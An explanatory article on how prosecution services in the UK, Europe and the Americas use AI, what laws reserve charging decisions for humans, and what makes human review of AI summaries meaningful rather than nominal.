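# Human oversight of AI in public prosecution

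## What do prosecutors decide, and where does AI enter their work?

Human oversight of AI in public prosecution means the arrangements that let a person check, correct, reject or stop what an AI system produces in a criminal case brought by the state. Public prosecutors are the lawyers who decide whether to take a suspect to court, for which offence, and whether to continue once the case has begun. In recent years, some prosecution services have tried AI for tasks related to those decisions, such as summarising case notes, translating documents and drafting letters, while promising that people will still make the decisions. The scope of that promise depends on what prosecutors decide and what they have read before deciding.

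The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) is the main public prosecution service for England and Wales. Its head, the Director of Public Prosecutions, works independently under the superintendence of the Attorney General, who answers to Parliament for the service. Scotland has its own legal system and prosecution service, the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service (COPFS), under the Lord Advocate, currently Ruth Charteris. The Lord Advocate sits in the Scottish Government, but as Charteris (2026) wrote in the *Prosecution Code*, no one can require a Lord Advocate to start or abandon a prosecution.

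### One case, from police file to trial

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, two men fight outside a pub and one goes to hospital with a broken jaw. The police arrest the other, who says he was defending himself. They take statements from the injured man and two of his friends, and collect the hospital record, footage from a doorway camera and several thousand messages from the two men's phones.

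Under the CPS's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026), in force since 17 November 2026, the police may ask a prosecutor for early advice during an investigation, but they alone decide whether to continue or close it. (In Scotland, by contrast, prosecutors can instruct the police to make further inquiries.) When the police want a charge from the CPS, they send what the guidance calls a red file if they want a court to keep the suspect in custody, and a green file in every other case. The police charge some less serious cases themselves, on the same principles.

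The prosecutor now decides whether to prosecute this man and for which offence (the charging decision). *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*, issued by the CPS, sets a two-stage test, and a case must normally pass both stages.

The evidential stage comes first. The prosecutor must find a "realistic prospect of conviction" on each charge, which means that an objective, impartial and reasonable jury, bench of magistrates or judge, properly directed on the law, would be more likely than not to convict. This is a lower standard than the court's, which may convict only if it is sure of guilt. The prosecutor considers whether a court would admit the evidence, whether the evidence is reliable and credible, and whether other material might affect that assessment, including material that the police hold but have not examined. The prosecutor must also work out what the defence is likely to be. In the pub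 case, the decision at this stage depends almost entirely on the likely defence, because the dispute is over self-defence, not the broken jaw. A case that fails this stage must stop, however serious the injury.

Prosecutors next consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest. They weigh the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is a proportionate response, and whether a trial would expose sources of information that need protection. They usually prosecute unless the factors against it outweigh those in favour. There is no formula for weighing the factors, and one can outweigh several on the other side.

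The Threshold Test is a narrow exception to the full test for urgent cases. It allows a prosecutor to charge on reasonable suspicion if the case justifies an immediate charge, there are substantial grounds to oppose bail, prosecution is in the public interest, and identifiable further evidence is expected. The prosecutor must apply the full test once that evidence arrives.

Scottish prosecutors follow a similar path, with one large difference. For nearly all offences they need corroboration, which means evidence from at least two separate sources that a crime took place and that the accused committed it. Until June 2026 this was the core of the evidential test, which Charteris calls "essentially quantitative". The revised code adds a realistic prospect of conviction, worded almost the same as the English test, so prosecutors must now also judge whether a court would believe the evidence.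 The code also requires them to record their reasons, whether or not they act.

The prosecutor also decides which offence to charge. The broken jaw might support a charge of inflicting grievous bodily harm, or the more serious charge of causing it with intent. The charges should reflect the seriousness of what happened, give the court adequate sentencing powers and allow the case to be presented clearly. Prosecutors must not bring extra charges to pressure a defendant into pleading guilty to a few of them.

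After charge, the prosecution must disclose to the defence any material that may weaken the prosecution case or help the accused. Suppose that in one of the thousands of messages, sent an hour before the fight, the injured man told a friend he was going to "sort out" the suspect. That message would help the defence, even if the prosecution has no use for it at trial. The 2026 charging guidance provides for "proportionate" disclosure in magistrates' courts, which hear the less serious cases, but those provisions are not yet in force.

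The defendant may then offer to plead guilty to the lesser charge. The prosecutor must consider the victim's views where possible, may accept the plea only if the court can still pass a sentence that matches the offending, and must never accept it because it is convenient. Until the trial ends, prosecutors must reconsider the case as new material arrives, and change the charges or stop the case if it no longer passes the test. They should consult the investigator, but the CPS has the final responsibility for whether the case goes ahead.

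### What a language model does

The CPS (2025) has adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes software that sorts photographs or transcribes speech, but most of the new tools in prosecution offices contain a language model.

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to estimate which fragment of text is likely to come next. Asked to summarise case notes, it produces the summary fragment by fragment, each one a likely continuation of everything before it. In guidelines for advocates on advokatura.lv (2026), the Latvian bar says that the tools do not "think" and that their answers are the statistically most likely results from the training data. That description is a little too simple for current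 products, which developers also train to follow instructions and often connect to search engines and databases. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a chosen collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model along with the question. This gives the model better material to work from, but it still produces its answer by generating likely text.

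A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact. A made-up court case has the same form as a real one, with party names, a year and a plausible holding, so readers can't identify it from the wording alone. Courts are now used to fictitious authorities. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reported in November that the CPS had cited one for at least the second time.

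Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. A prosecutor shows this bias by watching ambiguous camera footage and still trusting an AI summary in which the footage "confirms" the victim's account. Human oversight is meant to catch the machine's errors, but because of automation bias, putting a person in charge of the output may not be enough.

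### What European prosecutors reported

The broadest comparison of prosecutors' use of AI comes from the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors (CCPE), which advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. For its October 2025 study, the CCPE (2025) surveyed its members about law, use, design and training, and John Sorabji of University College London analysed the answers. Members from 31 states replied, not including the United Kingdom.

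Most prosecution services reported that prosecutors made no general use of AI, or that its use was at an early stage. Prosecutors who did use it mainly did so for legal research, transcription, translation, anonymising decisions and time management. Several services had given their staff Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, though Belgium had provided no training in it. Austria went further than most, using AI to analyse large data sets and to prepare the facts in a structured form in very large cases. In Montenegro, the special prosecutor's office had written its own software for digital evidence and ran it on machines with no internet connection. Romania restricted its AI research tools to heads of department because of the cost.

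These are self-descriptions, which the CCPE did not set out to verify or rank. Answers of "no use" also covered different situations. Finland reported no systematic use, but individual prosecutors could experiment and had Copilot on their computers. Slovenia reported no official use, but its prosecutors could use tools on the open internet if they entered no personal data. German prosecutors did not use AI, but the German police could, and the results might end up in the prosecutors' material. The study best covers official systems as they stood in 2025. Such information goes out of date quickly, and in June 2026 the French Ministère de la Justice (2026) called some of its own experiments from a year earlier already outdated.

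The respondents saw no present threat to prosecutors' independence and little risk of bias, reasoning that AI only supported simple tasks. Luxembourg's prosecutors used Copilot for grammar checks and "document analysis", and Czech prosecutors also had it for document analysis. Analysing a document is less simple than correcting grammar, which does not affect the case. It requires deciding what in the document matters, and that is a good part of the evidential stage.

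In Britain, more than 400 CPS staff used Copilot in a 2024 trial for tasks that included summarising case notes (Government Transformation, *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence*). The CPS has since built a system for drafting letters and emails. According to its public record of the *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, a language model summarises and fills in the required information, and staff then amend and approve the text. Thirty staff were piloting the tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4, in August 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI tool used to draft UK criminal prosecutions correspondence* (2025). COPFS (2025) lists correspondence, documents and workflow automation among the things it may use AI for, and rules out using AI to make decisions.

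### Tools that come close to the decision

Three countries in the CCPE study differ from this pattern. Denmark has no AI tools made for prosecutors but lets them use general ones for many purposes, including prosecution strategy and the prediction of case outcomes, though not to make prosecutorial decisions. France and Latvia were developing more specific tools.

The French experiment covered common prosecutions with similar facts, such as road traffic offences in which the accused's state of mind hardly matters. A system predicted the outcome to support the prosecutor's approach, and the prosecutor had to verify and validate the prediction. These offences were a sensible choice, because a model is most likely to predict well when cases are similar and little depends on intention. But the CCPE gives no accuracy figures and does not report how often prosecutors rejected a prediction, so readers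 cannot tell whether the validation had any effect. In a separate experiment on old, closed files, prosecutors tested whether AI could draft formal requests, such as those for a search or a wiretap.

It is unclear whether the road traffic trial is still running. AI Justice Atlas' *France* (2026), a University of Oxford project's survey of the country as at June 2026, does not mention it. The survey found no reports of predictive justice in use as of February 2026, and it interprets a 2019 French law as prohibiting the prediction of decisions. These findings seem to conflict with what the French respondent told the CCPE. The trial may have ended, or it may have been too small to notice.

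In France, software for reading case files has clearly advanced. Prosecution offices in the Paris region have tested Albert, a government system that retrieves and summarises material. Mon Assistant Pénal, in development since May 2025, is meant to take a case file uploaded by a prosecutor, detect the type of offence, answer a set of predefined questions for that offence and highlight the relevant passages. A general assistant for ministry staff and magistrates, who in France include prosecutors, went live in May 2026. In June the ministry held AI workshops on themes that included summarising case files, helping to draft decisions and "scoring" files, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *IA au service de la Justice* (2026).

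In 2025 Latvia's Prosecutor General's Office told the CCPE that it was developing an AI tool to make decisions in petty crime, such as minor theft, more consistent. By July 2026, according to AI Justice Atlas' *Latvia* (2026), the design was a language model that retrieves from statutes, guidelines, explanations of case law and a selection of good past decisions, which are anonymised. It analyses the material in a new case and recommends either the next procedural step or the sentence. The offences now also include driving under the influence of drink or drugs, and the office wants to be able to add others. Prosecutors are not to rely on the output alone. The Atlas calls the tool a pilot in one place and a development project in another, so prosecutors may not yet have used it in a live case.

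A recommended sentence matters more in Latvia than it would in England because Latvian prosecutors can themselves close a minor case with a penal order. Two people caught with the same amount of alcohol in their blood should not get different penalties because different prosecutors handled their cases, and a system that shows each prosecutor how colleagues decided similar cases could help. But if prosecutors begin to agree with one another, it is hard to tell from the statistics whether they have better information or have all begun to accept the same suggestion.

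### How a summary can shape a decision

AI summaries are far more common than AI recommendations, and their influence on a decision is harder to see. Suppose the prosecutor in the pub fight case is short of time and asks an AI assistant to summarise the phone messages. The summary is fluent and every sentence in it is true, but it omits the message about "sorting out" the suspect, which was one line among thousands and used slang. The prosecutor weighs the self-defence claim, finds nothing to support it, concludes that a jury would more likely than not convict, and charges the suspect. The prosecutor made that decision and can give reasons for it, but never saw the message it should have depended on. Unless someone goes back to the phones, the defence may not hear of the message either.

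A search can do the same damage when it leaves out a relevant document. Checking the output for mistakes helps little in either case, because what is there is correct. Only a comparison with the original material would reveal the omission, but the reason for using the tool was to avoid reading all of that material.

Prosecutors have always depended on other people's summaries. A police report is a selection, and officers miss things, so a prosecutor who reads every page is the wrong benchmark for AI. But an officer who has worked on the case can explain why a message seemed unimportant, whereas if a model made the selection, there may be nobody to ask who has read the messages.

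Several selections of this kind can also be made before the file reaches the prosecutor. Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* that police forces often adopt AI systems separately, so a prosecutor may receive files that passed through quite different software. Police.AI, which develops tools for the police, is working on systems to prepare case files and check their quality, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027, as Police Professional reported in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*. According to the same article, oversight "cannot simply mean having a person somewhere in the process", and someone must remain responsible for establishing that the information is accurate. In the pub case, the prosecutor would have had to open the phone messages to do this.

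## Which decisions must a human prosecutor make?

Prosecution services commonly promise that people will make the decisions, but the legal basis for that promise varies. In some countries, a constitution or statute reserves decisions for a human prosecutor. Others have only internal guidance, which the service can change. Data protection law adds a general rule on fully automated decisions. Most of these rules cover the final decision, while Finland's also covers how it is written.

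### National rules

Germany has the strictest rule. According to the CCPE, its constitution requires humans to make prosecutorial decisions, which rules out using AI to generate them. Neither the prosecution service nor an ordinary act of parliament can waive such a requirement. It is less clear who generates the decision when a prosecutor accepts a charge proposed by an AI system, and the CCPE's summary cites no article or judgment that would settle the point. The question has been mostly theoretical so far, since German prosecutors reported using no AI.

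Slovenia's State Prosecution Service Act bars prosecutors from using automated processing that could lead to a decision interfering with someone's rights or obligations, unless the processing is only part of the process and a prosecutor makes the decision. The act is broader than data protection law because it protects companies as well as people and covers "personal or other data". As the CCPE describes it, the act would still allow a system to sort the evidence, propose the offence and draft the decision, as long as a prosecutor took the final step.

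Finland's prosecution service has issued a recommendation that bars AI from drafting official decisions, so even a prosecutor who has already decided a case may not ask a language model to write up the decision. It also bars prosecutors from using AI with confidential material, which must include much of a criminal file. The Finnish rule is stricter on drafting than the Slovenian one but has a weaker legal basis, because the service can change its own recommendation.

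Most states in the CCPE study had no legislation specifically on prosecutors' use of AI. In those states, data protection law is often the only binding rule on whether a person or an AI system may make a decision.

### Solely automated decisions

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), applies when authorities process personal data to prosecute crime. It applies instead of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and expressly covers prosecuting authorities. Because it is a directive, each member state must pass its own legislation to implement it.

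Under Article 11, states must prohibit any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. States may allow such a decision only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, need further protection, and states must prohibit profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data.

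A charge clearly has an adverse legal effect on the accused. A decision to drop a case helps the suspect, but it can significantly affect the victim, whose data the Directive also protects. Article 11 therefore probably covers both decisions. It does not reserve them entirely for humans, however, so a parliament could authorise a computer to issue speeding penalties if drivers could have a person look at their case. States may add stronger protection than the Directive requires, as Slovenia has done.

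The GDPR allows some automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive makes no exception for a suspect who consents. *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities in the Article 29 Working Party, also stresses that under the Directive, unlike the GDPR, consent alone can never justify processing sensitive data. People cannot choose freely when dealing with an authority that can compel them.

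The United Kingdom put the same rule into Part 3 of its Data Protection Act 2018 and has since loosened it. The regulator, the ICO, explained in *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* that under the old text an authority could not take a significant decision by solely automated means unless the law required or authorised it. The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), as first passed, also required the authority to notify the person in writing.

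The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced those sections, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018* as amended, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The old prohibition now applies only to significant decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data. An authority may automate even these if the law requires or authorises the decision, or if the decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the authority process. It may automate any other significant decision if it tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and provides human intervention.

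Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the parallel change to the UK's version of the GDPR as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The same description fits Part 3, except where sensitive data is involved. In the pub fight case, the hospital record of the broken jaw is health data, so a charge based partly on it would probably still fall under the prohibition. A shoplifting charge based on till records and a store detective's statement might not.

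Prosecutors are also exempt from providing the safeguards where this is necessary to avoid prejudicing a prosecution, as long as they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The human check can therefore come after the decision, and the person concerned may not know that a machine made it. Ministers can define what counts as meaningful involvement through regulations approved by Parliament.

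None of this allows the CPS to automate charging. *The Code for Crown Prosecutors* assigns both stages of the charging test to prosecutors, and COPFS has ruled out AI decisions in Scotland. But in cases without sensitive data, keeping charging decisions with humans in Britain now depends on prosecution rules and policies, with much less support from data protection law than in 2025.

### When a score is the decision

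A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to avoid if any human signature exempts a decision from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

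The case depended on whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied. The article covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The CJEU held that the word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a score plays "a determining role" in whether a person gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

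The judges also worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. The rule would not apply to SCHUFA, because it did not lend money, and the bank could not explain the score, because it generally did not have the information.

The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not apply directly to prosecutors, but its interpretation of "decision" should still carry over fairly well to the Directive. Article 11 of the Directive also refers to a decision based solely on automated processing, and the two laws define profiling in the same words. Both could also be evaded in the same way. Suppose a police system rated the strength of each case, and prosecutors charged almost everyone above a certain rating. Calling the rating "preparatory" would defeat the purpose of Article 11, just as it would have defeated the purpose of Article 22 of the GDPR.

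The argument about the gap in protection is weaker in prosecution. It relied partly on the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the Directive's right of access does not include that information. The gap also arose because one company produced the score and another acted on it. A prosecution service that runs its own tool does both, so it cannot claim that someone else holds the explanation.

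Courts have not yet settled the question. The EDPB (2026), the board of EU data protection authorities, said the case law on the Directive was at an early stage, and none of the rulings it listed as examples concerned automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling is not binding in the UK because it came after Brexit. But the *Data Protection Act 2018* requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which leads to a similar inquiry.

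Anyone who relied on the ruling against a prosecution service would also need evidence that prosecutors draw strongly on the tool. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that lenders drew strongly on the score. For prosecutors, the equivalent evidence would be figures on how often they depart from a tool's recommendation, and the CCPE has no such figures for the French road traffic experiment. Even a very high rate of agreement would be ambiguous, because in simple cases prosecutors might have reached the same result without seeing the prediction.

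The SCHUFA reasoning could plausibly apply to the Latvian tool, which recommends a procedural step or a sentence, if prosecutors came to follow it almost always. It is much harder to apply to a summary of phone messages, which recommends nothing but can settle the outcome if it leaves out the message that mattered. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) found a similar problem in public decisions on migration and asylum, and argues that legal definitions of automated decisions fail to cover systems that assist officials instead of replacing them. Nearly all the AI now in prosecution offices assists officials in this way.

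### CEJA's guidelines for the Americas

Guidelines from the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, known by its Spanish initials CEJA, cover assistance as well as replacement. They are not binding. The author, Pizarro Zúñiga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, starts from the principle that AI may never fully automate or replace a decision that the law explicitly assigns to prosecutors. The list includes:

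- formalising a case, which in several Latin American systems means formally telling a suspect that they are under investigation for particular acts
- charging
- asking a court for precautionary measures, such as detention before trial
- negotiating alternatives to a trial
- any other decision that could affect the fundamental rights of the people involved.

Even where AI only supports a decision, people must always review its results and correct them when necessary.

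The guidelines sort uses of AI by risk. They prohibit uses that lack human control, replace the prosecutor in a substantive decision, or infringe rights out of proportion to their purpose. The example they give is a system that determines the risk of reoffending with no human supervision.

Uses of AI are high-risk if they influence an investigation or the exercise of a prosecutor's powers. They include helping to choose the charge, recommending detention, guiding the decision to prosecute or dismiss, and setting priorities between cases. Pizarro Zúñiga also puts summaries in this group if prosecutors may use them to build their theory of the case. This is stricter than the view most European prosecutors gave the CCPE, and the pub fight case suggests it is right. The group also includes automated messages to victims of domestic violence, because an abuser who lives with the victim could impersonate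 the victim and obtain details of the case.

Low-risk uses, such as scheduling, digitising and anonymising documents, have no direct effect on legal decisions or rights. They usually need only basic records and periodic reviews.

The boundary between high and low risk is not always stable. The guidelines treat an early decision about a case's complexity as high-risk but the distribution of work among prosecutors as low-risk, even when the system uses "estimated legal complexity" to distribute it. If the system underestimates the complexity of a fraud case and sends it to an overloaded junior prosecutor, the mistake may well affect the result.

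### Three borderline tasks

Closing complaints that are out of time is less safe to automate than it seems, because the time limit depends on the offence. In England and Wales, for example, prosecutors generally have six months to start a case of common assault, but there is no such limit for assault causing actual bodily harm. A punch thrown seven months ago may therefore be too old to prosecute as common assault but still recent enough to prosecute as the more serious offence. A system that closes the complaint has also chosen the offence, which is part of the charging decision.

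Pizarro Zúñiga classes such closures as high-risk and asks whether they would be legally valid. In most countries of the region, the law gives these decisions to prosecutors and does not let them delegate, so a closure without any real involvement by a prosecutor could be open to challenge. In practice, though, administrative staff often make these decisions, which somewhat weakens the case against automation, since the software may be replacing a clerk rather than a prosecutor. A sensible arrangement would let software calculate the dates and pass on every complaint that is clearly in time, while a prosecutor reads those it would close. Closures need this check more because someone will later notice a complaint wrongly kept open, while perhaps only the victim will know about one wrongly closed.

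Ranking cases is harder to classify, because every file stays open and, in theory, a prosecutor will decide each one. But in an office with more cases than it can handle, those at the bottom wait until witnesses forget, evidence disappears or the time limit passes. Slovenia's statute might not apply, since the ranking need not lead to a formal decision. The SCHUFA reasoning might apply if a case's position in the list determines whether anyone investigates it. Prioritising cases is high-risk under the CEJA guidelines. Pizarro Zúñiga warns that such tools move discretion to places where few people see it, such as the choice of data and settings. An office could reduce this problem by having a senior prosecutor set and publish the criteria, and by having people read a random sample of low-ranked files.

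When a language model drafts the reasons for a decision, it matters whether the prosecutor has already decided. A prosecutor who has read the file, decided and noted the main grounds can use the model much as earlier prosecutors used a secretary. If the model receives the file first and produces a reasoned decision, it has chosen the result as well as the wording. In *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, Andrews and McCants (2026) illustrate this with a suggested test: give two chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, the same news report about a shooting at a sheriff's deputy's car in Albuquerque, and ask each for a charging memorandum. One may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault, both in fluent, professional prose. Andrews and McCants add that both chatbots will probably invent facts, such as body camera footage when there was only a dashboard camera.

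This illustration gives no error rate, and better models may invent less. The difference in the charges is the more lasting problem, because either document could look convincing to a prosecutor who saw only that one. Finland's ban prevents this completely but also bans the harmless kind of drafting. Slovenia's rule permits both kinds.

### Should a person have to decide?

One argument for reserving decisions for human prosecutors holds even if AI makes no mistakes. A criminal charge is an exercise of state power, and somebody must answer for it. Andrews and McCants argue that an office cannot properly account for its decisions once AI output has replaced its prosecutors' own work. They also say that AI leaves no audit trail of the authorities behind its conclusions, which is too sweeping because an office can store the question, the documents retrieved and the answer. But a stored answer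 only records what the system produced. When a victim asks why the case stopped, a prosecutor has to be able to give reasons and defend them. Pizarro Zúñiga also objects on democratic grounds that the companies and programmers who design these systems do not face the same public control as the people who make and apply the law.

Discretion is another reason to leave the decision to a human prosecutor. A designer who turned the public interest stage of the English test into a score would have to set the weight of each factor before seeing the cases. A language model doesn't need these weights to be set beforehand, but it is difficult to know how much weight it has given each factor.

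The argument from mercy concerns cases that meet every ordinary test for prosecution. Suppose a father drives carelessly and his own child dies in the crash. The evidence is sufficient and the harm is grave, but a prosecutor may still conclude that a trial would serve no purpose. A model could suggest the same and might argue for it well. But showing mercy means choosing not to use a power one holds, and the model has no power to prosecute. Because the argument is about authority, making models more accurate would not answer it.

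The main reply is that human judgment also produces unequal treatment, and a person charged more harshly than others for the same conduct is no better off because a human was responsible. Pizarro Zúñiga thinks AI could help reduce this inequality. Senior prosecutors issue instructions on how to handle each type of crime, but these are often scattered across long technical documents that a busy prosecutor cannot consult for every case. AI could find the relevant instructions, detect contradictions between them and remind the prosecutor of missing steps. In pretrial detention decisions, a well-controlled risk tool could reduce the influence of intuition and stigma.

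Countries have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Latvia's tool for petty crime is meant to promote consistency. Denmark is otherwise permissive, but it does not let prosecutors use AI for that purpose, according to the CCPE.

Consistency has little value if the decisions are consistently wrong. A system that learns from past cases can learn a bias that only some prosecutors had, and will then apply it everywhere. Past records also omit things that influenced the original decisions, such as how a defendant behaved at a hearing. A common standard would make charging fairer if prosecutors differ because of habit, haste or prejudice. But if they differ because they noticed something that isn't in the data, it would remove what reserving decisions for humans is supposed to protect.

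An office can use AI to pursue consistency without showing prosecutors its output before they decide. The CEJA guidelines describe systems that check completed files against the instructions and report possible breaches. An office could extend this to charging. Prosecutors would decide on their own, the software would then flag decisions that differ from those in similar cases, and a senior colleague would ask why. That would leave the charging decision with a person and still expose unequal treatment. However, it would not save the prosecutor any time, and overloaded offices turn to these tools largely to save time.

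## When is human oversight real and when is it nominal?

Most rules that reserve a decision for a prosecutor do not specify how closely the prosecutor must examine an AI system's output. Oversight is real if the person has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. It is nominal if the person cannot test the output, or does not, before approving it. The signature on the file is the same in either case, so telling them apart requires looking at how the reviewer works.

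### What data protection regulators ask for

The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* makes a great deal depend on "meaningful human involvement" but does not define it. The UK regulator set out its current view in draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. Under the draft, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect it
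- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision about an individual. Spot checks are not sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning, the involvement is meaningful, even though all the data came from the machine.

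The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers the UK GDPR and refers readers to separate guidance for Part 3 of the Act, which applies to prosecutors making charging decisions. But Part 3 uses the same phrase, so the criteria are a reasonable guide to what that phrase means for prosecutors. The ICO had already summarised its own position and the EDPB's in similar terms in 2019, saying that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, must not apply it routinely, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft from May, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

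The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must let the reviewer intervene, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, be free to override the system, and have intentions that fit the role. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these conditions into practical questions, such as whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not bind prosecutors, but its questions suit a prosecution office well.

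### What a prosecutor needs

A prosecutor who reviews AI output needs legal competence, because the law determines what a summary should contain. In the pub fight case, the message about "sorting out" the suspect matters because the dispute is over self-defence. An administrator could confirm every name and date without noticing that anything was wrong. The prosecutor should also know how the particular tool tends to fail, for instance that it often misses slang. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on real cases in which the system was wrong.

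The prosecutor also needs the source material in a usable form. A prosecutor who receives a summary of phone messages without the messages themselves can judge only whether the summary is plausible. Software can link each sentence of a summary to the message behind it, which makes checking much faster, but these links do not help the prosecutor find messages that the system left out.

Enough time is harder to secure, because the offices that lack it are the most attracted to AI. Pizarro Zúñiga observes that many prosecution offices in the Americas have adopted AI without rules for governing it, and that human supervision has been offered as the safeguard. He questions whether nominal oversight "is really a safeguard for fundamental rights", since the region's workloads make supervision "limited or downright impractical". Even where supervision happens, he adds, it loses much of its effect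 if the reviewer lacks the technical and organisational means to examine the output critically. On this argument, naming a reviewer who has no time to review protects neither the accused nor the victim, though it may protect the office by giving it someone to blame when a case goes wrong. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats and wants each failure to trigger an inquiry into the whole system.

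Prosecutors usually have formal authority to reject an output because law or policy gives them the charging decision, but their office can weaken that authority in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A prosecution office would create a milder version of this problem if accepting a suggested charge took one click while rejecting it required a written explanation and a supervisor's approval. Prosecutors' authority should also extend beyond individual cases, so that one who discovers that a tool keeps omitting messages that contain slang has a way to stop colleagues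 from relying on it.

Oversight is real only if prosecutors can reject an output without being harmed for it. The ICO said that reviewers must be confident of this, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Performance targets can cause such harm even without disciplinary action. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and the EDPS says that many processed them without proper review. Similarly, a prosecutor who opens the phone records in every case will finish fewer cases than a colleague who trusts the summaries, so an office that judges both by the number of cases finished penalises the one who checks.

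A prosecutor could have all of this and still check badly by looking only for support for the charge, which is why the EDPS's condition about intentions matters. Prosecutors in many systems have a duty of objectivity, and Pizarro Zúñiga wants AI tools to give equal weight to evidence of guilt and innocence. The person checking the tool also has to weigh both equally.

### Reading an output and checking its source

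Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Police Professional, distinguishes a person who reads an AI output and finds it reasonable from one who checks it against the underlying evidence. Only the second person performs a source check, which compares the output with the original evidence or legal authority.

Reading for plausibility catches some errors. A prosecutor will notice if a summary attributes a broken jaw to the wrong man or puts the arrest before the fight. But a language model produces likely text, so its mistakes tend to be plausible. If a witness said "I think he pushed him first" and the summary omits "I think", nothing in the summary looks odd. The prosecutor has to open the statement to see that the witness was unsure.

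A prosecutor can check an AI summary against its source in two directions. The first is to take each sentence of the summary and look for the evidence behind it, which exposes statements that are false or more certain than the evidence supports. The second is to read the evidence, note what matters, and check that the summary includes it. Only the second reliably exposes omissions, but it takes far more work when a one-page summary covers several thousand messages, because the work grows with the length of the evidence rather than the length of the summary. An office that promises to "check AI outputs against the source" should therefore specify which direction it means.

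### Why omissions are harder to find

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave nothing in the text to look up. The clearest measurements come from medicine and concern AI checkers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes from consultations. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single error, either a missing fact or a statement that the researchers had added or altered. They then tested whether AI judges would score the flawed note below the clean one. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

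Rewording the instructions or asking the judge several times did not make the judge usable. Results improved when the system first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. The more sensitive of two methods built this way flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of those without one.

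*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap on a very different task, in which three older language models reviewed answer keys for word exercises. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had planted, but two of them recovered only 10% to 15% of the correct entries the researchers had removed. The largest model recovered 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that was already complete.

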